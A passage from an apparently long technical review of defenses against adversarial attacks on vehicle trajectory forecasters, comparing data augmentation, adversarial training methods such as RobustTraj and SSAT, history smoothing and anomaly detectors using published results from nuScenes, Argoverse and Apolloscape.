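| Apolloscape | Heuristic | 2.01 | 3.84 | 1.34 | 3.21 |
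| Apolloscape | Data-driven | 2.24 | 3.53 | 0.54 | 3.02 |

Jiao and colleagues call the improvement from both methods "very limited". That description fits the ADE attack, where error fell by 2 to 22%, but not the sideways attack, where data-driven augmentation cut error by 39 to 65%. However, the directional score lets errors to the left and right cancel, so a forecaster can score well and still be inaccurate.

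On Argoverse 1, data-driven augmentation reduced ADE by 0.64 m under the ADE attack but increased it by 1.07 m on normal histories. On Argoverse 2, it reduced ADE by 0.09 m under attack and increased it by 1.20 m on normal histories. Few developers would accept that, since nearly all driving happens without an attacker. Heuristic augmentation raised the error on normal histories much less, but it made the forward attack on Argoverse 2 a third more damaging. Jiao and colleagues suspect that regression with rich context, such as maps and other vehicles, is harder to augment than image classification. Mismatched targets may also have contributed to the poor results, if the decoded histories drifted away from the recorded futures.

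### Training on sensor and tracker noise

More recent work on augmentation deals mainly with measurement error, not attacks. *Mind the Noise* (2026) tests DeMo++, a current transformer forecaster, on positions that other vehicles report by radio (vehicle-to-everything, or V2X, communication). These positions are noisy because they come from satellite positioning. The histories contain 1.5 seconds of sensor noise, with a standard deviation of up to 0.2 m, followed by 3.5 seconds of V2X noise, with a standard deviation between 0.1 and 2 m. *Mind the Noise* reports that forecast errors begin to rise at intermediate V2X noise levels. At high levels, the path to which DeMo++ assigns the highest probability is often the least accurate of its six.

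Retraining on noisy data seems to solve much of this problem. *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (2026) covers five forecasters, which handled sensor noise well but not V2X noise. Retraining worked better than cleaning the input with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a moving object's position from noisy measurements. At noise levels similar to those in training, the retrained forecasters lost almost no accuracy. At higher levels, their error grew by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 4 for the original forecasters. This is encouraging for robustness to stronger noise, but the study tested only random noise.

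Simulated noise also has to resemble the real errors. A tracker that places a pedestrian too far left in one frame will probably do so in the next, whereas ordinary Gaussian noise is independent from frame to frame. Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, therefore simulated the error $e_t$ with an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk that drifts back toward zero:

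$$e_{t+1}=e_t-\lambda e_t\,\Delta t+\sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\xi_t .$$

Here $\xi_t$ is a new Gaussian draw and $\lambda$ is 0.15, so if $\Delta t$ is 1, each error carries over 85% of the previous one. For each pedestrian, they drew $\sigma$ from the error sizes of a real tracker. They trained three recent pedestrian forecasters and tested them on real tracker output from Oxford Town Centre, a video of a shopping street. Every version also received an estimate of how uncertain each position was. The figures are best-of-20 ADE in meters.

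| Training data or input treatment | MART | VISTA | SingularTrajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tracks | 0.81 | 1.57 | 0.91 |
| Clean tracks, Kalman filter at test time | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Output of the same tracker | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Clean tracks plus independent Gaussian noise | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Clean tracks plus time-correlated noise | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Time-correlated noise gave the lowest error for all three forecasters, although for MART it barely beat Gaussian noise. It may have beaten training on the tracker's own output because simulation supplies new noise on every pass through the data, while the tracker's output contains only one noisy version of each path. Da Silva Martins and colleagues warn that training on tracker output can overfit one tracker's quirks, but this seems a less likely explanation because the test used the same tracker, so overfitting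 should have helped. The table doesn't include errors on clean histories, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the noise training lost on them.

Correlated noise also resembles a drivable attack more than independent noise does, because the positions drift together instead of jumping around. But its direction is still random, and Da Silva Martins and colleagues did not test it against attacks.

Position noise doesn't prepare a forecaster for a tracker that loses a car altogether. *SAIL* (2026) includes two augmentations that resemble this failure more closely. One drops random points from the history, and the other keeps only one continuous stretch of it. Both are mainly meant to improve forecasts of rare maneuvers.

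The apparent benefit of augmentation can also depend on the score. *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (2025) measures how much a forecaster's best-of-6 ADE grows when it moves to an unfamiliar dataset. With one augmentation strategy, this increase shrank from 0.310 to 0.252 m for the forecaster EP-Q but stayed at 0.35 m for QCNet. The paper counts QCNet as less robust with augmentation because its relative increase rose from 88 to 102%. But those percentages imply that QCNet's error on familiar data fell from about 0.39 to 0.34 m, so its error on the unfamiliar dataset also fell, from about 0.74 to 0.70 m.

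## Adversarial training

Augmentation leaves the choice of change to chance or to a fixed rule, while adversarial training leaves it to an attack on the current network. The method comes from image classification, where Cao and colleagues described it in 2022 as the most effective and most widely used defense. If $w$ stands for the network's weights and $\mathcal{L}$ for the training loss, the objective is

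$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{(H,F)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in C}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f_w(H+\delta),\,F\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximization is the attacker's search from before. The outer minimization is ordinary training, except that the network trains on the altered histories.

### One training step

1. Take a batch of recorded histories $H$ with their true futures $F$.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run a few rounds of PGD on each history. This gives a harmful change $\delta^*$.
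3. Run the forecaster on $H+\delta^*$ and compare the forecast with the recorded future.
4. Hold $\delta^*$ fixed and update the weights: $w' = w-\eta\,\nabla_w\,\mathcal{L}(f_w(H+\delta^*),F)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.
5. Discard $\delta^*$ and start again with the next batch, because the old changes exploited weights that the network no longer has.

Each round of PGD takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. An update without an attack requires one forward-backward pass, while an update with two rounds of PGD requires three and one with 20 rounds requires 21, so developers use few rounds during training.

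A short attack is acceptable only if it finds input changes nearly as harmful as the worst ones. Otherwise, the network learns to resist weak attacks, and its training loss can be low even though a stronger attack would still cause large errors.

Standard adversarial training did poorly on forecasters that sample several futures. Cao and colleagues tried it on AgentFormer with nuScenes data and shifts of up to 0.5 m. ADE under attack fell from 5.09 to 3.81 m, but ADE in normal traffic rose by about a third, from 1.86 to 2.52 m. Their explanations are that random sampling misdirects the attack used in training and that altered histories can teach the network to rely less on the history.

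### Why sampling misleads the attack

A forecaster such as AgentFormer turns one history into $K$ paths by drawing $K$ values $z_1,\dots,z_K$ of its latent variable. The obvious attack raises the error of the best path:

$$\max_{\delta\in C}\;\min_{k\le K}\;\lVert f(H+\delta,z_k)-F\rVert^2 .$$

The draws of $z$ change from one round of PGD to the next, so the gradient does too. Suppose a car drives straight, but the forecaster's path drifts left for positive $z$ and right for negative $z$. The attack raises the error by pushing the forecast further left after a positive draw and further right after a negative one. In a two-round attack that samples one path per round, the second push undoes the first about half the time, and the network then trains on a nearly unaltered history.

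Taking the best of several predicted paths adds a further difficulty, because the gradient depends only on the path currently closest to the true one, and a different path may be closest after one step.

An attacker can average the gradient over many draws, a technique known as expectation over transformation. This works well enough for a single attack, but in adversarial training the extra draws would add computation to every update.

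### Learning to ignore the history

Even a perfect attack can do damage in training. Take a forecaster that predicts how far a car will travel in six seconds from its measured speed $\hat v$. The average speed is 10 m/s, and the forecast is $60+b(\hat v-10)$ meters, where training sets the weight $b$. The car really travels $60+6(v-10)$ meters, so $b=6$ is right for unmodified data. If the attacker can shift the measured speed by up to 1 m/s, the worst-case error for $b$ between 0 and 6 is

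$$(6-b)\,\lvert v-10\rvert + b .$$

For a car at 10.5 m/s, $b=6$ gives a worst-case error of 6 m, and $b=0$, which ignores the measured speed, gives 3 m. For a car at 13 m/s, the errors are 6 m and 18 m respectively. Ignoring a feature of the history is the best response when its real variation is smaller than what the attacker can fake. Speeds in city traffic vary by far more than 1 m/s, so it still makes sense for a forecaster to use them. But the sideways drift at the start of a lane change may be only a few tens of centimeters, which an attacker with a 1 m allowance can imitate or hide.

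A CVAE can easily learn to ignore the history, because its latent variable encodes the true future during training and the network can reconstruct that future even when the history is useless. Cao and colleagues point out that the history encoder can also magnify a small change without limit, since nothing in training bounds its sensitivity. A 0.5 m shift on the road may then become a very large disturbance inside the network. If the encoded history is mostly noise, the network learns to predict from the latent variable alone.

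They demonstrated this effect on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A CVAE received the top left quarter of each image, which stood in for the history, and predicted the other three quarters, which stood in for the future. They trained the network on clean quarters, quarters with random black and white specks, and quarters with adversarial noise.

When trained on clean data, the network completed digits to match the visible quarter, but when trained with adversarial noise, it produced the same digit for a given value of the latent variable, whichever quarter it received. To measure this, Cao and colleagues generated ten completions for each of the 10,000 MNIST test images and used a classifier with 99% accuracy on MNIST to record its confidence that each completion showed the original digit. Confidence fell as the noise increased, and adversarial noise lowered it more than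 random specks did. An adversarial bound of 0.1 was enough to make the network ignore the visible quarter.

The demonstration makes the mechanism plausible, but AgentFormer's results suggest that it learned to ignore the history only partially. If a forecaster ignored the history completely, no change to the history could affect its error. After standard adversarial training, AgentFormer's ADE was 2.56 m without an attack and 6.81 m with shifts of up to 1 m, so it was clearly still using the history in a way that an attacker could exploit.

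### RobustTraj

RobustTraj, the method that Cao and colleagues proposed, changes both halves of the objective. The training attack no longer samples. It uses the mean $\mu$ of the distribution from which the forecaster would draw its latent variable:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\lVert f(H+\delta,\bar z)-F\rVert^2,\qquad \bar z=\mu(H+\delta).$$

Each history now has only one path, so successive rounds of PGD work on the same problem. Each round recomputes the mean from the altered history, which lets the attack exploit the latent variable as well as the rest of the network. Cao and colleagues call this the deterministic attack.

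The weights then minimize a sum of three terms, where $\psi(H)$ is the encoded history:

$$\mathcal{L}(H+\delta^*,F)\;+\;\mathcal{L}(H,F)\;+\;\beta\,\lVert\psi(H+\delta^*)-\psi(H)\rVert .$$

The first term is the usual loss on altered histories. The clean-data term $\mathcal{L}(H,F)$ gives the network a fixed target while the attacks change with the weights. The last term penalizes the network when a small change on the road causes a large change in the encoded history.

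Cao and colleagues trained with two PGD steps, using adaptive step sizes so that even a short attack could use the full perturbation budget. One step gave worse results, and more than two made little difference. For testing they used twenty steps, about where the damage stopped growing. An update with two attack steps, one perturbed batch and one clean batch takes roughly four times the computation of a normal update.

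The attack can shift each coordinate by up to 0.5 or 1 m, with no limits on speed or steering. Only the generated driving data described earlier accounts for vehicle dynamics.

The errors below are best-of-5 ADE in meters on nuScenes. Standard adversarial training uses the original recipe with the sampled attack.

| Forecaster | Training | Clean, 0.5 m | Attacked, 0.5 m | Clean, 1 m | Attacked, 1 m |
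|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | No defense | 1.86 | 5.09 | 1.86 | 8.57 |
| AgentFormer | Standard adversarial training | 2.52 | 3.81 | 2.56 | 6.81 |
| AgentFormer | RobustTraj | 1.91 | 2.73 | 1.95 | 2.86 |
| Social-GAN | No defense | 4.80 | 10.52 | 4.80 | 20.15 |
| Social-GAN | Standard adversarial training | 6.43 | 8.34 | 6.55 | 14.63 |
| Social-GAN | RobustTraj | 4.95 | 5.20 | 5.07 | 6.94 |

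At 0.5 m, RobustTraj cut AgentFormer's error under attack by 46% and raised its clean error by less than 3%. At 1 m, it cut the error under attack by two thirds. Other scores moved in the same direction, but by less. On nuScenes, the miss rate is the share of cases in which no predicted path stays within 2 m of the true one. Under the 1 m attack, it was 88% without a defense and 51% with RobustTraj. With RobustTraj on unmodified histories, it was 31%.

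RobustTraj's loss of clean accuracy is probably understated, because it trains on extra data that the undefended forecaster didn't have. In *AdvDO*, Cao and colleagues added similar generated paths to AgentFormer's training data without adversarial training, and clean ADE fell from 1.83 to 1.69 m. Compared with an undefended forecaster trained on the same data, RobustTraj might raise clean ADE by around 0.2 m instead of 0.05 m.

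### Which parts of RobustTraj matter

Cao and colleagues added the components one at a time to a smaller AgentFormer with a single transformer layer and no map. The figures are again best-of-5 ADE in meters.

| Training of the smaller AgentFormer | Clean, 0.5 m | Attacked, 0.5 m | Clean, 1 m | Attacked, 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 2.05 | 6.86 | 2.05 | 11.53 |
| Standard adversarial training | 2.75 | 5.44 | 2.78 | 9.20 |
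| Deterministic attack | 2.61 | 3.88 | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Plus penalty on the encoded history | 2.29 | 3.76 | 2.31 | 4.28 |
| Plus clean-data loss | 2.23 | 3.71 | 2.19 | 3.83 |

Most of the gain in robustness came from replacing the sampled attack, which cut the attacked error at 1 m from 9.20 to 4.35 m. The two loss terms together removed only another half a meter and mainly improved clean accuracy. In the earlier ablation, adding the generated driving data further improved clean accuracy but barely changed the attacked error.

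Cao and colleagues also tried two training attacks that avoid sampling by targeting only part of the network. One maximized the change in the encoded history, and the other the change in the latent variable's distribution. At 1 m, models trained with these attacks had errors under attack of 4.78 and 4.71 m, compared with 4.35 m for the deterministic attack. Both still worked far better in training than the sampled attack, which supports the explanation that sampling was the main obstacle.

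A small penalty weight $\beta$ is enough. With $\beta=0.01$, clean ADE was 2.19 m and attacked ADE was 3.91 m at the 0.5 m limit. With $\beta=0.1$, the value that Cao and colleagues chose, clean ADE was 2.29 m and attacked ADE was 3.76 m. Raising $\beta$ to 10 increased clean ADE to 2.57 m without making the forecaster more robust.

### Reasons for caution about the robust errors

The network trained on the deterministic attack is also tested on that attack, while standard adversarial training uses a different one. Cao and colleagues partly address this with a second test using Zhang and colleagues' attack, which limits speed and acceleration. At 1 m, AgentFormer's ADE was 3.34 m without a defense, 3.52 m after standard adversarial training and 2.21 m with RobustTraj. RobustTraj's advantage carried over to another attack. Standard adversarial training increased the error because the attack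 was mild enough that the loss of clean accuracy outweighed the gain in robustness.

RobustTraj's error also grows surprisingly little with the size of the attack. Doubling the limit from 0.5 to 1 m raised AgentFormer's ADE by only 0.13 m. As the earlier two-car example showed, shifts of up to 1 m can make a car appear 1.33 m/s faster than it is and 1 m ahead of its true position. A forecaster that extended this apparent motion would be off by an average of 5.3 m over the next six seconds. RobustTraj's attacked ADE is only 0.91 m above its clean ADE, even though its low clean error suggests it can still tell fast cars from slow ones.

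One possible explanation is the best-of-5 score. If the five paths cover a range of speeds, one may land near the truth even when the measured speed is wrong. The forecaster could also get some information about speed from the map or from other cars. Alternatively, twenty rounds of PGD may have missed this simple change. The deterministic attack maximizes the error of the path at the latent mean, but the test scores the best of five sampled paths, so the attack isn't designed to find the worst case for that score. Testing the forecaster on exactly this shift would take a few minutes and would help show whether PGD missed it.

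Cao and colleagues also connected AgentFormer to a planner that repeatedly chose the best of several candidate paths for the self-driving car. The attack altered a sequence of forecasts with shifts of up to 1 m and averaged its gradients over random draws. They report ten cases in which the car collided when it used the undefended forecaster but not when it used RobustTraj.

This is useful evidence that better forecasts can prevent crashes, but it doesn't establish a collision rate. The ten cases were chosen because the undefended version crashed in them, so the comparison could only favor the defense and leaves out any scene where RobustTraj might cause a new crash. Even if the cases were a random sample of scenes where the undefended version crashes, zero collisions in ten would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. The other cars also followed their recorded paths, so they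 couldn't react to the self-driving car.

### SSAT

Jiao and colleagues addressed a different problem. An attack can shift a forecaster's predicted positions in any direction by any amount, so its effect is harder to define exactly than that of an attack on an image classifier, which has a list of classes. Their method, semi-supervised semantics-guided adversarial training (SSAT), gives the forecaster a few internal variables that have a meaning in traffic and trains those as well.

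The feature extractor from LaneGCN first turns the histories and the map into a long list of numbers. An encoder then compresses this list into three groups of latent variables, and a decoder produces the forecast from them:

| Latent variables | Meaning | Distribution | When labels are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | Time headway to the car in front | Log-normal | The car visibly interacts with a car in front |
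| Three class probabilities | Straight on, left or right | Categorical | The car's intention is clear over a long enough period |
| The remaining variables | No assigned meaning | Gaussian | Never |

Time headway is the time between two successive cars passing the same point. A car that follows 20 m behind another at 15 m/s has a headway of 1.33 seconds. Jiao and colleagues preferred headway to speed and acceleration because drivers keep a fairly stable headway, while their speed and acceleration change constantly. From Argoverse 1, they estimated a log-normal distribution of headways with parameters 0.0682 and 0.647. Its median is 1.07 seconds, and about two thirds of drivers fall between 0.56 and 2.04 seconds.

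Many cars have no label because they have no car in front or no clear intention. The distributions give the network a training signal in these cases. For each group of variables, a separate network called a discriminator learns to distinguish the encoder's values from random draws from the intended distribution, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. This design is called an adversarial autoencoder. "Adversarial" refers here to the competition between the encoder and the discriminators, not to attacks on the input.

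Where labels exist, the network also minimizes

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{3} g_i\ln z_i \;+\;(g_{\text{lon}}-z_{\text{lon}})^2 .$$

Here $g_i$ is 1 for the true direction and 0 for the other two, $z_i$ is the predicted probability of direction $i$, and $g_{\text{lon}}$ and $z_{\text{lon}}$ are the true and predicted headways. If a car is driving straight and an attack lowers the predicted probability of that direction from 0.9 to 0.2, the direction term rises from 0.11 to 1.61. The labels always describe the original drive, so the network learns to recover the true direction from the altered history.

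After initial training on normal data, each training example goes through these steps:

1. PGD alters the history of one target vehicle by up to 1 m and leaves all other vehicles unchanged.
2. The network predicts the latent variables and the future path from the altered history.
3. If the forecast error is below a threshold, the attack has failed and the example is skipped.
4. Otherwise, the network updates on the forecast error, the discriminator losses and any available labels.
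5. If the attack has changed the most probable direction, the label loss receives extra weight.

The extra weight makes the network correct a wrong maneuver before it refines positions. The position loss serves a similar purpose. It is quadratic for errors below 1 m and linear above that, so a 5 m error counts as 4.5 instead of the 12.5 a fully quadratic loss would give, and a few extreme attacks can't dominate the update.

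Jiao and colleagues argue that separating the variables also limits how much of the forecast an attack can affect. An attack that makes a car appear faster should change the headway variable but not the direction. The training encourages this separation but doesn't guarantee it.

### SSAT's average results

Jiao and colleagues tested SSAT against the same three attacks they used on their augmentation baselines. They trained three copies of each defended forecaster, one on each kind of attack, and averaged their errors. The averages therefore include errors on attacks that a copy wasn't trained on. As before, the last two columns measure only error in the attacked direction.

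| Dataset | Training | Clean ADE (m) | ADE attack (m) | Sideways attack (m) | Forward attack (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 1 | No defense | 1.43 | 5.17 | 1.66 | 3.78 |
| Argoverse 1 | Standard adversarial training | 1.67 | 3.79 | 0.67 | 2.44 |
| Argoverse 1 | SSAT | 1.75 | 3.51 | 0.61 | 1.76 |
| Argoverse 2 | No defense | 0.79 | 4.52 | 1.27 | 3.17 |
| Argoverse 2 | Standard adversarial training | 1.06 | 3.67 | 0.64 | 1.89 |
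| Argoverse 2 | SSAT | 1.20 | 2.67 | 0.53 | 1.44 |
| Apolloscape | No defense | 1.78 | 3.93 | 1.54 | 3.42 |
| Apolloscape | Standard adversarial training | 1.87 | 3.68 | 1.15 | 3.05 |
| Apolloscape | SSAT | 1.87 | 2.90 | 0.41 | 1.26 |

SSAT had lower error under attack than standard adversarial training in all nine comparisons. The improvement ranged from 7% on Argoverse 1 under the ADE attack to 64% on Apolloscape under the sideways attack. On both Argoverse datasets, SSAT was less accurate than standard adversarial training on normal histories. On Argoverse 2, its error on normal histories was 1.5 times the undefended forecaster's. Some of this loss comes from the autoencoder, since Jiao and colleagues noticed a slight drop in accuracy even before adversarial training and attribute it to the compression. A variant called Mixup-SSAT, which blends altered and normal scenes, recovers part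 of the loss but is less robust than SSAT.

The directional errors are signed averages, and undefended LaneGCN already predicted cars 0.25 m too far back on unmodified Argoverse 1 data. If adversarial training made forecasts more cautious and therefore shorter, forward error under attack would fall even if the forecasts were no more accurate. The ADE column avoids this problem and shows a 7 to 27% advantage for SSAT over standard adversarial training.

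The labels that give SSAT its name help, but the change of architecture may matter more. Jiao and colleagues trained a version on Argoverse 1 that keeps the three distributions but uses no labels. Under the forward attack, its error, averaged in the same way, was 1.84 m, against 2.44 m for standard adversarial training and 1.76 m for SSAT, so most of the improvement came from the autoencoder and the distributions. Under the sideways attack, the version without labels was no better than standard adversarial training (0.68 against 0.67 m), and adding labels reduced the error to 0.61 m. Under the ADE attack, the labels account for about half of a small gain.

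These results suggest that sampling is probably not the only reason standard adversarial training is weak. The original LaneGCN doesn't sample a latent variable, yet standard adversarial training cut its ADE under attack by only 6 to 27%, depending on the dataset. The same method cut the error of AgentFormer and Social-GAN, which do sample one, by 21 to 27%. The comparison is rough because the attacks and averages differ. Forecasting may also be hard to defend when an attacker can imitate real differences in speed and direction.

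### Training on drivable attacks

*AdvDO* compares training on vehicle-model paths with training on search paths. The experiment used the standard recipe, without any of RobustTraj's changes to the loss, and Cao and colleagues present it as a preliminary test.

Training on drivable paths lowered AgentFormer's ADE under the vehicle-model attack from 3.39 to 2.54 m and its miss rate from 44.0 to 36.4%. But on unmodified histories, the miss rate rose from 28.2 to 35.1%, and the share of forecasts that left the drivable area rose from 4.7 to 8.1%. After this training, the attack raised the miss rate only slightly, largely because the forecaster already missed more often without an attack.

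Against the weaker search by Zhang and colleagues, the forecaster trained on drivable paths had a slightly higher ADE than the undefended one (2.42 m compared with 2.34 m). The copy trained on paths from that search had a higher ADE than the copy trained on drivable paths under both attacks, and it also had a higher miss rate on unmodified histories, at 37.8%.

### Adversarial training since 2024

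The 2025 review *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* still lists RobustTraj and SSAT as the adversarial training methods for forecasters, along with a defense based on causal inference. It also criticizes the field's focus on white-box attacks. In March 2026, Schumann and colleagues called research on countering attacks against forecasters "very limited".

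Several newer projects apply adversarial training to other parts of the driving system. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) comes closest to forecasting. It trains UniAD, a single model that combines perception, prediction and planning, by injecting noise into each module and adjusting the weights of the modules' losses so that none dominates. This made driving in the CARLA simulator more robust to attack. But an attack on a combined model can also succeed through perception, so the result doesn't isolate how well the model withstands an altered path.

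*Adv-BMT* (2025) trains driving policies on artificial collisions. The method picks a possible collision as the final frame, then predicts backward to find how the other car could have got there. Rules then filter out unrealistic motion. Policies trained on these scenes did better both on replayed drives and in collision tests.

*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) describes a two-stage version of the min-max game for planners. The method first trains a traffic model to disrupt a fixed planner with up to two attacking vehicles, then fixes the traffic model and trains the planner against it on 90,000 scenes from the nuPlan dataset. This avoids a new search for attacks at every update, but the planner could still have weaknesses that the traffic model never learned to exploit.

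The attackers in both projects create real danger by driving into the car's path. An attack on a forecaster instead causes a wrong prediction of where a car is going. A planner that copes well with dangerous drivers might brake in time when a forecast is wrong, but it could just as easily brake for a predicted lane change that never happens.

### Why the methods can't be ranked

RobustTraj reports a 46% improvement under attack, SSAT up to 73% and the *AdvDO* experiment 54%, but these percentages measure different things. RobustTraj's 46% is the reduction in total ADE. The *AdvDO* figure matches the share of the attack-induced increase in ADE that training removed, (3.39 − 2.54)/(3.39 − 1.83), while total ADE fell by only 25%. By the *AdvDO* calculation, RobustTraj's improvement would be 73%. SSAT's 73% is for sideways error on one dataset.

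The test conditions differ as well:

| | RobustTraj | SSAT | AdvDO training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | AgentFormer, Social-GAN | LaneGCN features with an autoencoder | AgentFormer |
| Data | nuScenes | Argoverse 1 and 2, Apolloscape | nuScenes |
| Test attack | Shifts of up to 0.5 or 1 m per coordinate | Shifts of up to 1 m with three different goals | Changes in steering and acceleration |
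| Main score | Best-of-5 ADE | ADE or directional error, averaged over three trained copies | ADE and miss rate |

Even under the shared 1 m limit, an attacker can cause more error on nuScenes than in SSAT's Argoverse tests. On nuScenes, stretching the history by 1 m at each end can move a simple extrapolation 9 m off after six seconds. In the Argoverse tests, where the history has 20 positions a tenth of a second apart and the forecast covers three seconds, the same stretch moves the extrapolation only about 4.2 m. A defended error of 3 m in one setting is therefore not directly comparable to the same error in the other.

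Forecasters also differ in robustness without any defense, as the attacks on ADAPT and Wayformer showed, and training data affects how robust they are. In *STEP*, Schumann and colleagues found that FJMP, AutoBot and Wayformer lost less accuracy under attack when trained on the large and varied Argoverse 2 than when trained only on German roundabouts. A defense applied to a fragile forecaster has more error to remove, so it can easily show a larger percentage reduction.

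The RobustTraj study and *AdvDO* both tested AgentFormer on nuScenes under the attack by Zhang and colleagues, which is the closest they come to a common test. RobustTraj's ADE was 2.21 m at the 1 m limit, compared with 2.42 m for the forecaster trained on drivable attacks. The attack also seems to have been stronger in the RobustTraj study, since it raised the undefended error to 3.34 m there and to only 2.34 m in *AdvDO*. These results favor RobustTraj, but they compare a full training method with standard adversarial training, and neither study tested RobustTraj on attacks generated through a vehicle model. The obvious missing experiment is to train one copy of AgentFormer on each kind of attack, using RobustTraj's loss for both, and test each copy on both kinds.

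## Detecting and smoothing suspicious histories

Developers who can't retrain a forecaster, as adversarial training requires, can instead check each history before the forecaster receives it and smooth the suspicious ones. Zhang and colleagues tried this by looking for frequent changes of acceleration, the same sign of an attack that their augmentation was based on. PGD produces these changes because its objective has no term that rewards steady driving.

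The variance of the acceleration over the history measures this jerkiness. An Apolloscape history has six positions half a second apart, which give four accelerations. For a car at constant speed, all four are zero. If an attacker moves the third position 0.2 m forward, the accelerations become 0.8, −1.6, 0.8 and 0 m/s², with a variance of 0.96. A car that brakes steadily at 3 m/s² has a variance of zero, because its acceleration doesn't change. But a car that starts braking at 3 m/s² halfway through the history has accelerations of 0, 0, −3 and −3 m/s² and a variance of 2.25, more than twice that of the attacked history.

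### Two detectors based on acceleration

Zhang and colleagues' simpler detector flags a history if the variance exceeds a threshold. Their other detector is a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible. Its inputs are the size and direction of the acceleration. They fitted both detectors on normal trajectories and randomly altered copies, so the fitting data contained no real attacks.

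On Apolloscape, the threshold worked better than the SVM, catching 88% of attacked histories but also flagging 27% of normal ones. Accuracy was similar for attacks on all three forecasters. Zhang and colleagues say the result confirms that acceleration variance is the main difference between attacked and normal histories. The SVM may also have learned details of the random changes that real attacks don't share.

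The attacker in these tests knew the defense, but Zhang and colleagues don't describe one who also tries to keep the variance under the threshold. The detector would probably catch fewer than 88% of such attacks.

### Smoothing the history

Their filter replaces each position $s_i$ with the average of three neighboring positions:

$$s_i'=\tfrac13\,(s_{i-1}+s_i+s_{i+1}).$$

If one position is 0.2 m out of line, the filter spreads the error over three positions, shifting each by 6.7 cm. This reduces the largest acceleration from 1.6 to 0.27 m/s². Randomized smoothing, which Schumann and colleagues tested in 2026, instead combines forecasts from many randomly perturbed copies of the history.

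Zhang and colleagues tried the filter in three ways on Apolloscape:

| Use of the filter | Error under attack | Error on normal histories |
|---|---|---|
| Every history, at test time only | −13% | +28% |
| Only flagged histories, at test time | −12% | +6% |
| Every history in training and testing, plus augmentation | −26% | +11% |

Smoothing every history at test time hurt normal forecasts because the forecaster had trained on unsmoothed histories. Smoothing only flagged histories kept most of the benefit and avoided most of the harm. The results are close to those expected from the detection rates, since 88% of a 13% reduction is 11% and 27% of a 28% increase is 8%.

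Training on smoothed histories removes the mismatch but requires retraining. It helped FQA in particular because the filter dampens changes to the last two positions, on which FQA depends. In the earlier case of a fake lane change, the train-time defense reduced the forecast's leftward error from 1.27 to 0.91 m, and the self-driving car would have braked at 6 m/s² instead of 12. In another case, an attacker driving about 10 m ahead varied its speed to make the forecaster predict braking, which raised the rearward error from 0.22 to 2.99 m. Smoothing worked there because it evened out the speed.

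These gains are useful, but most of the error the attack adds remains. Without a defense, the attack raised ADE on Apolloscape to about 3.4 times its normal value, and a 26% reduction leaves it at roughly 2.5 times.

### What an alarm can safely trigger

Attacks on real roads would presumably be rare, so even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a car's forecaster processes a million histories and 100 of them are attacks. At Zhang and colleagues' detection and false-alarm rates, the detector would flag 88 attacks and about 270,000 normal histories, so about one alarm in 3,000 would be real.

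This is tolerable if an alarm does nothing more than trigger the filter. On Apolloscape, the clean ADE of GRIP++ was 1.97 m, so a 6% increase adds about 12 cm on average, which will seldom change a planner's decision. The benefit is also small, since a 12% reduction lowers the attacked ADE from 7.14 to about 6.3 m. Over the million histories, the filter would add nearly 120,000 m of error to normal forecasts and remove about 86 m from attacked ones, so smoothing is worthwhile only if a few very wrong forecasts matter far more than many slightly worse ones.

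Braking at every alarm would make the car undrivable. If the car forecasts ten vehicles twice a second, it processes a million histories in about 14 hours, so 270,000 false alarms would mean more than five a second. Many of these would overlap, because successive histories of the same vehicle share most of their positions, but the car would still brake almost constantly. Unnecessary braking was also the attacker's goal in the fake lane change. To brake wrongly no more than once an hour, the car would need a detector with a false-alarm rate of about 0.0014%.

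### Learned detectors

In *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories*, Jiao, Bai and colleagues (2023) built detectors that also use the map and the surrounding traffic. This context could help distinguish normal braking behind a queue from the same braking on an empty road, which is suspicious.

Their supervised detector learns from both normal and attacked scenes:

1. Train a feature extractor as part of an ordinary forecaster, then freeze it. It turns the histories and the map into 128 numbers.
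2. Train an encoder to compress these to 32 numbers, so that normal scenes end up close together and attacked scenes far from them.
3. Train an SVM to separate normal from attacked scenes using the 32 numbers.

The second step uses contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing pairs of examples. Let $s_i$ and $s_j$ be the encoded vectors of two normal scenes, and $a_1,\dots,a_M$ those of the attacked scenes in the same batch. The loss for the pair is

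$$\mathcal{L}_{ij}=-\ln\frac{e^{\,s_i\cdot s_j/\tau}}{e^{\,s_i\cdot s_j/\tau}+\sum_{m=1}^{M}e^{\,s_i\cdot a_m/\tau}},$$

where the dot product measures similarity and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in it. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1, the two normal scenes have a similarity of 0.8, and the batch contains one attacked scene. If the attacked scene is just as similar to the first normal scene, the loss is 0.69. If its similarity is only 0.6, the loss is 0.13.

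Their unsupervised detector trains only on normal driving. An autoencoder like the one in SSAT, with variables for headway and direction, compresses each scene to ten numbers and reconstructs the history from them. It should reconstruct unfamiliar motion poorly, so a large error raises an alarm.

Jiao and colleagues used Zhang and colleagues' method to create attacks that maximized either ADE or sideways error. They counted an altered history as an anomaly only if it pushed ADE above 5 m or sideways error above 1.5 m, so the tests provide little evidence about weaker attacks.

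The table gives the ROC AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random attacked history as more suspicious than a random normal one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Attacks seen in training | Argoverse 1, ADE attack | Argoverse 1, sideways | Argoverse 2, ADE attack | Argoverse 2, sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on acceleration | Same kind as in the test | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
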